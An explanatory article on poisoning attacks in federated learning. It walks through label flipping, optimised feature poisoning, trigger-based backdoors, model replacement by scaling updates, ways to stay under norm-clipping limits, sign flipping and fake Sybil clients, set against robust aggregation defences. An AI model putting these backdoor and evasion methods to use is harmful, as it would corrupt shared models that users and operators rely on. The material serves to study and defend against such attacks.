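# Data poisoning in federated learning and why some applications are more vulnerable than others

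## How federated learning works and what a poisoning attacker wants

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the clients that hold it, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server merges these changes into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the text people type includes passwords and private messages. Federated learning can train a keyboard's model on this text without copying it to a data centre.

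Data poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data. Federated learning is vulnerable to this because whoever controls a client also controls part of the training that the server never sees. The damage varies widely by application. A small share of malicious clients may barely affect an image classifier, while the same share can get a chosen product recommended to most users of a recommender system (software that picks which films or goods to show each person). The way a round of training works explains this difference.

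### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides the usual training round into five steps. The server selects $n$ of the $N$ clients; if the clients are phones, it selects only from those that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client then trains the model on its own data, one small batch of examples at a time. For each batch, it calculates how changing each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The server collects and combines the clients' updates, each of which is the difference between the model a client ended with and the one it downloaded. Finally, the server applies the combined update to the global model.

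In federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the combination is a weighted mean:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{d_k}{d}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of selected clients, $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s update, $d_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $d$ is the total over the selected clients.

Suppose a parameter is 2.0 and three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples. After local training, their copies of the parameter are 2.4, 2.0 and 1.9, so their updates are +0.4, 0 and −0.1. The server computes 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.02, and the parameter moves to 1.98. The client with 100 examples sent the largest update, but the client with 600 examples outweighed it. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) also multiply the combined update by a server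 learning rate, which lets the operator make each round's change larger or smaller.

Honest clients send different updates because their data are non-IID. Data would be IID (independent and identically distributed) if the examples were assigned to clients at random, so that each client's error equaled, on average, the error over everyone's data. On real phones, each dataset reflects one person's habits, and McMahan and colleagues allow for a client's error to be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall error. An odd update is therefore not enough to show that it came from an attacker.

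Some parameters are relevant to only some clients. Models that deal with words, products or people represent each one by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts until things that behave alike have similar lists. A simple recommender predicts how much a user will like a film by multiplying their two embeddings entry by entry and adding the results. For example, a user with embedding (1, 2) and a film with embedding (0.5, 1) give a score of 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5. Changing the film's embedding changes its score for every user, but a phone whose owner has never come across the film may have little or nothing to contribute to that embedding.

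### Phones and institutions

Cross-device training runs on thousands to billions of personal devices. Google's Gboard keyboard, which has around a billion installations according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, uses it for next-word prediction. Avent and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a typical project selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Most phones never take part. If the server selects 1,000 phones out of 100 million in each of 1,000 rounds, a given phone has about a 1% chance of ever being selected.

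Cross-silo training joins between 2 and 100 organisations, and usually all of them take part in every round. The Chinese bank WeBank has used federated learning to rate the credit of small enterprises, which *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists as a real deployment.

One hijacked phone among a hundred million is almost worthless to an attacker, but one hijacked hospital among ten would influence every round of training. Shejwalkar and colleagues still think model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk in cross-silo projects, because the members have contracts with one another and professionals maintain their software. This argument covers only how hard it is to get in, not how much harm an attacker could do from inside.

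### What the server cannot see

An engineer who suspects poisoning in an ordinary data centre can search the training set for mislabelled or strange examples, but a federated server never receives the training data. It could examine the updates instead, but they also reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues noted that with a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words the user typed.

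Some operators therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of a round's updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that this also protects attackers. The server cannot detect an anomalous update or trace it to a client when it sees only the sum.

### Changing the data or changing the update

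In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples on the malicious clients, for example by relabelling every handwritten 7 as a 1, and the clients then train as instructed. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself before the client sends it, which gives much finer control. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(*x*, *y*), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. An attacker who writes the update directly can set that gradient to 50, which no choice of training data could produce.

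Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model poisoning with data poisoning in a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients. An attacker needed 8 malicious clients (0.01%) with model poisoning, and 400 (0.5%) with data poisoning, to make the model complete certain sentences with the attacker's chosen word half the time.

Data poisoning requires less access, however. The attacker doesn't have to break into the training software, so they may be able to do it on more devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because poisoned data always results in some update, but whether model poisoning is stronger in principle is unsettled. Avent and colleagues conjectured that it is provably stronger but knew of no formal statement, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles,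 Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work that suggests equivalences between the two.

### Hijacked clients and fake ones

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) found the research literature split over where malicious clients come from. Papers about hijacked devices assume the attacker controls less than 1% of clients, while papers about fake clients, which the attacker creates, assume more than 10%. This difference makes their results hard to compare.

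Attacking with real phones is also harder and more expensive than using fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker must either pay about $25 per device and gain full control of each, or rent or build a network of infected phones. The attacker must then evade malware scanners and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. A fake client can be an Android emulator, and one computer can run many of them. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) introduced the first model-poisoning attack that relies on fake clients, which send updates that pull the global model towards a useless model chosen by the attacker. Security researchers call creating many false identities a Sybil attack, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a prominent form of collusion.

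Mozaffari and colleagues expect attackers to use hijacked devices against Gboard and Siri, which have protections against fake devices. They expect attackers to use fake clients where a client is just an account on a social network. They also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker hijacks a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generator to supply many fake clients with plausible data.

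### What the attacker is after

The crudest attack, called an untargeted attack, aims to make the model worse on all inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, on which a federated model reaches about 85% accuracy. Untargeted attacks reduce that to between 78% and 82%, depending on the share of clients that are malicious. A competitor could profit from a drop of that size. The operator might never notice, because it has no clean model for comparison and might assume that 80% is the best the task allows.

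A targeted attack changes a model's output only for chosen inputs, classes or items. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an early one by Bhagoji and colleagues that changed how a model classified a single randomly picked image.

A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a particular feature, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be artificial. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a self-driving car mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign if the stop sign has a particular sticker on it, which someone has to put there. Other triggers occur naturally, so nobody has to add them. In an example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The attack in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) falls between the two. It uses an image-editing model to put realistic black sunglasses on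 people in the training photos, so the trigger is something a person could wear. Any of these models can pass an ordinary accuracy test, because few of the test images contain the trigger.

In recommender systems, the attacker often wants to sell something. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) gives economic gain as the purpose of promoting an item. The attack in *PipAttack* (2021) moves a chosen item up in other users' recommendations while keeping the recommendations good overall, so users have little reason to complain.

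An attacker may instead want to demote an item. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) gives the traditional names, "push attack" for promotion and "nuke attack" for demotion. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) measured demotion in a film recommender that was not federated. In one setting, the target film's predicted rating among the targeted users fell by about 85% of the distance to the minimum rating of 1, so a film at 4 stars would drop to about 1.5.

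### Measuring the harm

Researchers usually measure untargeted attacks by loss of accuracy, which is the accuracy of a model trained without the attacker minus that of the attacked model, in percentage points. They usually measure backdoors by attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. A success rate means little without the loss of accuracy, because an attacker who ruins the whole model has not hidden the backdoor.

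Metrics for promotion attacks count the users who see the promoted item. The hit ratio at $K$ is the share of eligible users who have the item among their top $K$ recommendations. Eligible users are usually those who haven't already bought or rated it. The exposure ratio at $K$ is nearly the same, but it covers only honest users and is averaged over the items if the attacker promotes several. *Spattack* (2025) introduces what may be called the subgroup attack, which aims to show the items to one group of users and keep them from everyone else. The paper therefore computes the exposure ratio separately for the two groups.

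Both ratios depend on the length of the list. *IndirectAD* (2025) compared lists of 10, 20 and 50 items in a recommender that was not federated, and every attack's hit ratio rose as the list grew. The hit ratio also counts users who would have seen the item without the attack. *AlignPoison* (2026) therefore subtracts the clean model's hit ratio from the poisoned model's on the same test cases and calls the difference the attack success rate. If an attack raises the share of users who see an item from 10% to 12%, the hit ratio is 12%, but the attack success rate is 2 percentage points.

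### Combining updates when some are malicious

The server combines updates using an aggregation rule, and a robust rule limits the effect of outlying updates. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two such rules, the median and the trimmed mean, in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed another, Krum, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) studied norm clipping, which limits the length of each update, on the reasoning that an attacker who inflates an update also makes it longer.

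The table applies each rule to one parameter and five equally weighted clients. Four honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which have a mean of 0.25, and one malicious client sends −10. In the definitions, $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the number of malicious ones.

| Rule | What the server computes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | The sum of the updates divided by $n$ | −1.8 |
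| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value, for each parameter separately | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, the mean after dropping the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of values (here one fifth at each end) | 0.2 |
| Krum | The one update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours | 0.2 (tied with 0.3) |
| Norm clipping | The mean after replacing each update $\Delta$ by $\Delta / \max(1, \lVert\Delta\rVert / M)$, where $M$ is the longest length allowed (here 0.5) | 0.1 |

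The mean is now negative, so the parameter moves the wrong way. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single malicious client can make a weighted average take any value, provided it knows the other updates. To make the mean of these five numbers −5, the client sends 5 × (−5) minus the sum of the honest updates, which is 1, so it sends −26.

The median barely changes, and it would be the same if the client sent minus a million. With two malicious clients, and honest values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the median is still 0.2. With three, one of the two middle values is malicious, so the attacker can set the median freely. The breakdown point of a rule is the fraction of malicious inputs at which the rule stops giving any guarantee. It is effectively zero for the mean, which a single client can break, and one half for the median. No rule can do better than one half, because at that point the server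 cannot tell which group is honest.

Norm clipping, by contrast, doesn't discard any updates. Each malicious client keeps a small, capped influence, and these influences add up. In the table, a single client can move the mean by at most 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 compared with sending an update of zero.

Despite these proposals, Mozaffari and colleagues wrote in 2024 that deployed applications used only the plain average. Cost and efficiency are part of the reason. Privacy is another, because the median needs the individual values, which secure aggregation hides. Researchers who use a Krum-type rule tend to prefer Multi-Krum, which averages the several updates with the best Krum scores. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof of its robustness only in February 2026.

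An attack below the breakdown point can still do harm. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is within the honest range, as the theory predicts. But the mean of the honest values is +0.1, so the model takes a step in the wrong direction.

Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule's error as the squared distance between its output and the mean of the honest updates, divided by the variance of those updates. For every rule, the worst-case value of this ratio is at least $f/(n-2f)$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. With 100 clients, this bound is 0.125 for 10 malicious ones, 2 for 40, and 24.5 for 49, so the guarantee becomes weak well before half the clients are malicious. Because the error is measured relative to the honest variance, the same ratio permits a larger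 error when honest clients differ more. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) showed in *Robust Distributed Learning* that with such varied data the breakdown point also drops below one half.

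## Poisoning through a client's training data

An attacker who poisons a client's training data can falsify the labels, the inputs or both.

### What the attacker changes

Label flipping leaves the training inputs unchanged but gives some or all of them wrong labels. In *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues describe a targeted version, which relabels one class as another (every dog is labeled a cat), and an untargeted version, which replaces every label with a random wrong one. Neither version requires knowledge of the model's architecture or the server's aggregation rule.

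Static flipping changes labels by a rule chosen before training starts. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a common untargeted rule turns class $y$ into class $9-y$, so 3s are relabeled as 6s. Dynamic flipping chooses the wrong label for each example. The attacker trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for the global model, and gives each example the label to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. If the surrogate rates a photo as 80% dog, 15% cat and 0.1% truck, with the other classes in between, the attacker labels it a truck. The global model will probably also assign that label a low probability, so the example produces a large error and a large update.

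Shejwalkar and colleagues observed that training on more flipped examples makes a client's update longer, and a robust aggregation rule may discard an update that is too long. Their attack therefore adjusts the number of flipped examples to suit the rule.

Feature poisoning changes the inputs and keeps the labels fixed. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, start from random examples and calculate how a small change to each input would affect the victims' error after training. They move each input in the direction that raises this error, update the model, and repeat. They also limit each input's length so that it cannot grow indefinitely. They tested the attack on medical images divided among six simulated clinics, injecting false examples equal to 20% of the attacked clinics' clean data. Randomly chosen examples raised the classification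 error from 6.9% to 7.7%, while optimised ones raised it to 28.6%.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to training images and gives them the label that the trigger should produce. BadNets was the first attack of this kind. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which averages results over many defences, BadNets succeeded 73% of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 74% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photos in ten classes). Targeted label flipping succeeded 27% and 9% of the time. A likely reason is that honest clients have many correctly labelled images of the targeted class, which counteract the flipped ones, but no images containing the trigger.

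### From one false label to the global model

Suppose the global model gives a photo of a dog an 80% probability of being a dog and a 15% probability of being a cat. Image classifiers usually measure error by cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the example's label. With the true label, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If a malicious client relabels the photo as a cat, the loss is −ln 0.15 = 1.90.

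The client now computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each parameter. One simple parameter is the baseline score for "dog", which the model adds to the dog score of every image. Its gradient is the probability the model gives to "dog", minus 1 if the label is "dog". That probability is 0.8 here, so the gradient is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 with the true label and 0.8 with the false one. Training moves each parameter in the opposite direction to its gradient, by the size of the gradient times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the true label raises the dog score by 0.02 and the false label lowers it by 0.08. The false label has four times the effect because the model already gives most of the probability to the true one.

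If ten equally weighted clients each take one step on a similar photo and all are honest, the server raises the dog score by 0.02. With one malicious client, the average is (9 × 0.02 − 0.08) / 10 = 0.01, and with two it is zero, so the model stays at 80% dog. More generally, if clients flip a fraction $f$ of the dog labels on clear photos, the steps cancel out when the model gives "dog" a probability of $1-f$. The model still predicts "dog" if $f$ is below one half.

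Flipped labels change the model's predictions more easily on ambiguous photos. A clean model might rate a photo as 60% dog and 40% cat because 60% of the similar training images are dogs. If the attacker relabels a fifth of those dog images as cats, the proportions become 48% dog and 52% cat, and the prediction changes to "cat". Experiments have not supported the strategy this suggests, which is to swap classes that the model already confuses.

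### Early experiments on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested targeted label flipping on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing. They divided each dataset at random among 50 clients, so the data were IID. The server selected five clients in each of 200 rounds and took the plain average of their updates. The share of malicious clients ranged from 2% (one client) to 50%.

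They measured the damage by recall, the share of a class's test images that the model labels correctly. The table gives the loss of recall for the class whose labels the attacker flipped, averaged over ten runs. The second column gives how many of 1,000 test images a model trained without the attack mislabeled in the same way.

| Swap | Confused without an attack | Recall lost at 30% malicious (points) | Recall lost at 50% malicious (points) |
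| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane to bird | 16 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Automobile to truck | 56 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| Dog to cat | 200 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Trouser to dress | 18 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Coat to shirt | 51 | 28.7 | 58.9 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 118 | 19.9 | 43.4 |

How often a clean model confuses two classes is a poor guide to which swap will do the most damage. The clean model confused dogs with cats twelve times as often as airplanes with birds, yet the two swaps did about equal damage. On Fashion-MNIST, swapping the most confused pair did the least damage when 30% of clients were malicious.

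Smaller shares did much less harm. The dog-to-cat swap caused no loss at 2%, a loss of 3.2 points at 4% and a loss of 7.9 points at 10%. All three shares are well above the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning on phones.

Overall accuracy reflects little of the damage. When 40% of clients were malicious, the model recognised no dogs, but its accuracy across all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. In a separate comparison of the six swaps, the recall of all the uninvolved classes together changed by at most 0.34 points. An operator whose model has hundreds of classes could easily overlook the loss of one.

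The effect also depends on when the malicious clients take part. When Tolpegin and colleagues confined the attack to the first 75 rounds, the model ended with roughly the same recall as a clean one, although a few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 rounds longer. When the attack began at round 75, the final model could be badly damaged, depending largely on which clients were selected in the last few rounds. With at least one malicious client in the final round, the model recognised 51.5% of coats, against 89.6% when all five clients were honest. Averaged over the three swaps, the difference was 24 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10.

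This recovery is possible because updates from honest clients keep correcting the effect of the false labels. If 5 of 50 clients are malicious and the server selects five at random, about 58% of rounds include no malicious client. An attacker can improve these odds by being available when others are not. Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and on wi-fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day, while an attacker could keep malicious phones plugged in. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving each selection a 60% to 90% chance of picking a malicious client. When at least 10% of all clients were malicious, recall could fall by more than 20 points. Below 10%, there were too few malicious clients to fill the extra places.

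Tolpegin and colleagues could also identify the malicious clients, even when these made up only 2% of the total, by comparing only the parts of each update that feed into the flipped class's score. However, their honest clients all had similar data, which makes a false update easier to recognise.

### Harming clients whose tasks are related

The attacks described so far damage one global model that all clients use. Sun and colleagues studied federated multi-task learning, in which each client has its own model and the server keeps a table, $\Omega$, of how strongly the clients' tasks are related. Training makes the models of related clients more alike, so that a client with little data can learn from similar clients, but this also lets an attacker harm a client without touching that client's data.

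In a direct attack, the attacker injects false examples into the victims' own datasets, while in an indirect attack, they go only into other clients' datasets. The false examples change those clients' models, and training passes part of the change on to related victims. Sun and colleagues calculate how a false example on client $s$ affects the error of victim $t$, and their result contains the factor $\Omega(t,s)$. If this factor is zero, changing the example has no direct effect on the victim. The larger it is, the more the attacker gains from each change.

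The experiments used half the clients as victims and, for indirect attacks, the other half as sources of false data. In one task, each client was one of 30 people, and the goal was to recognise from phone sensors whether the person was sitting. Direct attacks raised the victims' error from 2.6% to 29.4%, but indirect attacks raised it only to 3.4%. In another task, detecting landmines in radar images from 29 regions, indirect attacks raised the error from 5.7% to 7.4%. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger effect of indirect attacks in the landmine task to the stronger correlations between the regions.

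Their results for Parkinson's disease fit this explanation less well. The 42 patients' tasks were only weakly correlated, yet an indirect attack raised the typical error in predicting their motor symptom scores from 4.1 to 6.9. This was a regression task with a different error measure, so it is hard to compare directly with the landmine task. The experiments show that harm can spread between clients, but even these modest effects required false data on half of all clients.

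### Why poisoned data is usually weaker than a poisoned update

Unlike model poisoning, which can set an update to any value, data poisoning can produce only updates that real training would produce. In the dog example, the gradient for the baseline score always lies between −1 and 1, whatever the label, so a client that takes 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 can move that score by at most 10.

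Shejwalkar and colleagues compared data poisoning with model poisoning on FEMNIST, using plain averaging. Data poisoning on 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while model poisoning on a tenth as many clients lowered it to 73.4%. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, data poisoning lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and model poisoning by 9. Attackers can partly make up for the weaker effect of data poisoning by training on a very large false dataset, unless the server limits the size of each client's dataset.

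In some settings, though, the weakness disappears. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that an attacker can achieve the same result with false data as with false gradients, which clients in their setting send as updates. The theorem is about personalised learning, where each user $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$ and the server keeps a global model $\rho$. In the simplest version, training minimises

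$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures how badly a user's personal model fits their data $D_n$. The second sum pulls the personal models and the global model together, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull.

The proof assumes that each $\mathcal{L}_n$ is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, that the server's learning rate is constant, and that the attacker's false gradients converge to a fixed value. It also assumes local PAC* learning, which means that any honest user who provides enough data will, with high probability, get a personal model very close to the one that describes their data, whatever other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that personalised linear and logistic regression have this property.

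The attacker exploits that last guarantee. Suppose a model has one parameter, ten honest users each have so much data that their personal models stay at 0, and the attacker wants the global model to be 1. The second sum is smallest when the global model is the average of all the personal models, so the attacker needs a personal model of 11, since (10 × 0 + 11) / 11 = 1. The attacker generates many inputs and labels them as a model with the parameter 11 would. The system treats the attacker like any other user with plenty of data and learns a personal model of about 11, which moves the global model to about 1.

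Farhadkhani and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST with a linear classifier, ten honest users holding 6,000 images each, and one attacker. The attacker's 2,000 crafted images, equal to 3.3% of the honest data, made the global model label each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2, and so on. Some of these images had pixel values that no real image could have. A version restricted to valid pixel values worked equally well but needed many more images.

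The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but it may be impractically large. In linear regression with the squared penalty, a single example is always enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number. Such an example would be easy to detect. The attacker can instead use inputs of ordinary size, but the number of examples then grows with the square of the number of users. A thousand times as many users would require a million times as many false examples, which a phone could not process in a training round.

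The theorem also does not apply to most deep neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters without changing what it computes, so there is no single correct set of parameters to recover from a user's data. The theorem does apply if the clients train only the last layer of an otherwise fixed network and the attacker can create inputs that produce the required values at that layer.

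*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) concludes that, where the equivalence holds, defending against data poisoning is as hard as defending against false gradients, so the known limits on defences apply to both. For example, if 10 of 100 users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the average of the honest users' models will be less than one ninth of the largest distance between any two of those models. The argument is strongest for simple personalised models with few users and does not contradict the small effects that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured on neural networks with thousands of clients.

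### Why some datasets are easier to poison

The same share of false data can have very different effects on different datasets. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) investigated why, using linear classifiers trained centrally rather than through federated learning. Their attacker knew all the clean training data and added crafted examples equal to 3% of it.

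A linear classifier gives each example a single score and assigns it to one of two classes depending on whether the score is above or below a threshold. Suya and colleagues measured three properties of these scores. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The third, which we can call room, is the distance between the highest and lowest scores a poisoned example could have, given limits such as the valid range of a pixel.

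If the classes are far apart and compact, few examples lie near the boundary, so a small shift misclassifies few of them. If there is little room, each poisoned example can exert only a limited pull. Suya and colleagues proved a bound that reflects both effects:

$$\text{error after poisoning} \le L_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon \, \ell(\text{room})$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean model's average loss on clean data, which is low when the classes are compact and well separated. $\epsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned examples to clean ones, and $\ell(\text{room})$ is the loss on an example that is as wrong as the room allows. For the hinge loss, which many linear classifiers use, $\ell(\text{room})$ is 1 + room. If $\epsilon$ is 0.03, a room of 2 adds 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 to the bound. A room of 100 adds 3.03, and the bound is then uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

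The table shows results for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. Higher ratios should mean more resistance to poisoning.

| Dataset | Error before poisoning (%) | Increase in error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
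| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (emails, spam or not) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The damage follows the ratios far more closely than it follows the error rate before poisoning. The Adult classifier was wrong about a fifth of the time before poisoning and barely got worse. The filtered Enron classifier was almost perfect before poisoning but misclassified a third of the emails afterward. Tolpegin and colleagues had likewise found that a clean model's mistakes did not predict which label swap would do the most harm.

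These correlations come from a handful of datasets, and Suya and colleagues say they have not established a cause. Another of their experiments makes a causal link more plausible. They trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from neural networks of increasing quality. Better features separated the classes more clearly and left less room for poison, and the increase in error shrank. That increase had a correlation of −0.98 with each ratio. This suggests that clients who train a simple classifier on top of a good, clean pretrained network may be harder to poison.

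It is less clear whether the explanation applies to federated neural networks. Tolpegin and colleagues found CIFAR-10 more vulnerable to label flipping than Fashion-MNIST, which would fit the explanation if clothing is easier to separate than photos of animals and vehicles. But in the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, label flipping succeeded about three times as often on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, although MNIST digits are generally easy to tell apart. That benchmark used a different network for each dataset and averaged over many defences, so its results cannot isolate the effect of class separation.

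## Poisoning through the update a client sends

An attacker who writes the update directly still has to overcome plain averaging, which in a round of 100 clients shrinks each client's change to a hundredth of its size. The simplest way to counteract this is to multiply the change by 100 before sending it.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this method model replacement. The attacker first trains a complete malicious model, $w^*$, which does its normal task well but also contains a backdoor. The attacker then works out which update will make the next global model equal to $w^*$. If the server selects $n$ clients, weights them equally and uses a server learning rate $\eta$, the next global model is

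$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\Big(\Delta_{\text{mal}} + \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k\Big)$$

Setting $w_{t+1}$ equal to $w^*$ and solving for the malicious update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \frac{n}{\eta}(w^* - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\eta}(w^* - w_t)$$

The factor $n/\eta$ cancels the averaging. The attacker cannot see the honest updates, so it leaves out their sum. This approximation is good late in training, when the updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out. It is worse in early rounds, when all clients are learning the same common patterns and their updates point the same way. Backdoors planted late in training therefore tend to last longer.

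With $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, the factor is 100. Suppose a parameter is 2.0 and the attacker wants it to be 2.3. The malicious client multiplies the difference of 0.3 by 100 and sends +30. If the other 99 updates add up to +0.5, the parameter becomes 2.0 + (30 + 0.5) / 100 = 2.305. A server learning rate of 0.5 would double the factor to 200. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, a malicious client with a tenth of the round's examples needs a factor of only 10 when $\eta = 1$.

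An attacker who doesn't know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise the factor a little in each round and test the next global model for the backdoor. A factor below $n/\eta$ moves the model only part of the way to $w^*$, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this was often enough to plant the backdoor. If the server selects several malicious clients, they divide the update among themselves.

In CIFAR-10 experiments with backdoors that made the model classify certain cars as birds, one malicious client in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without lowering accuracy on other images. The rate then declined gradually as honest training continued. An attacker who could attack repeatedly needed to control only 1% of clients to match the success rate that data poisoning achieved with 20%.

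*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) presents a variant that multiplies only the malicious part of the update and leaves the part from normal training unchanged. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker using this variant has to take part in every round, because the model otherwise loses the behavior the attacker trained into it.

### What remains after norm clipping

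Model replacement needs a very long update, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose $w^*$ is at a distance of 1.5 from the current global model. With $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, the attacker sends an update of length 150. If the server clips every update to a length of at most 3, it scales the malicious one down to 3, and averaging then divides it by 100. The malicious update therefore moves the model 0.03 towards $w^*$, or 2% of the way. To cover the full distance, the attacker would need 50 malicious clients in the same round, or one in each of 50 rounds if no honest updates moved the model back.

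*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The server selected 30 clients per round, always including one malicious client, and the attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Limits of 10, 5 and 3 on an update's length allowed the attacker to move the model by at most 0.33, 0.17 and 0.10 per round, respectively. The limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on overall accuracy. The limit of 5 did not, although adding a little random noise to the model helped.

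The attacker in this experiment knew the limit, $M$. They trained the malicious model in short stages and, after each stage, moved it back toward the global model until the distance between the two was at most $M$ divided by the scaling factor. The scaled-up update then had a length of at most $M$, so the server did not clip it. Assuming the attacker knows $M$ is realistic because in some systems the server sends it to every client.

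If $m$ of the $n$ selected clients are malicious, clipping limits their combined effect on the model in one round to

$$\eta \times \frac{m}{n} \times M$$

The damage therefore depends on the attacker's weight in the average, $m/n$, and on the limit on update length, $M$. The operator chooses $M$ but cannot make it much smaller than the honest updates without slowing honest training. In the digit experiment, a limit of 3 had almost no effect on honest training because honest updates were usually shorter than 2. If honest clients had often sent updates of length 10, the operator would have had to raise the limit, which would have let the attacker send larger updates too.

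Other robust rules define an outlier differently, but they too must tolerate the normal differences between honest clients' updates. Attackers exploit this by finding the largest harmful change that still looks normal. The untargeted attacks below differ mainly in how they choose the direction of that change and estimate its maximum size.

### Reversing the honest update

In sign flipping, each malicious client trains honestly and sends the negative of its update. The attacker needs only the malicious clients' own data. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) tests this attack without scaling the updates. If 10% of clients do this and their honest updates would have resembled the honest average, the overall average becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the honest one, so the model still moves in the right direction but more slowly.

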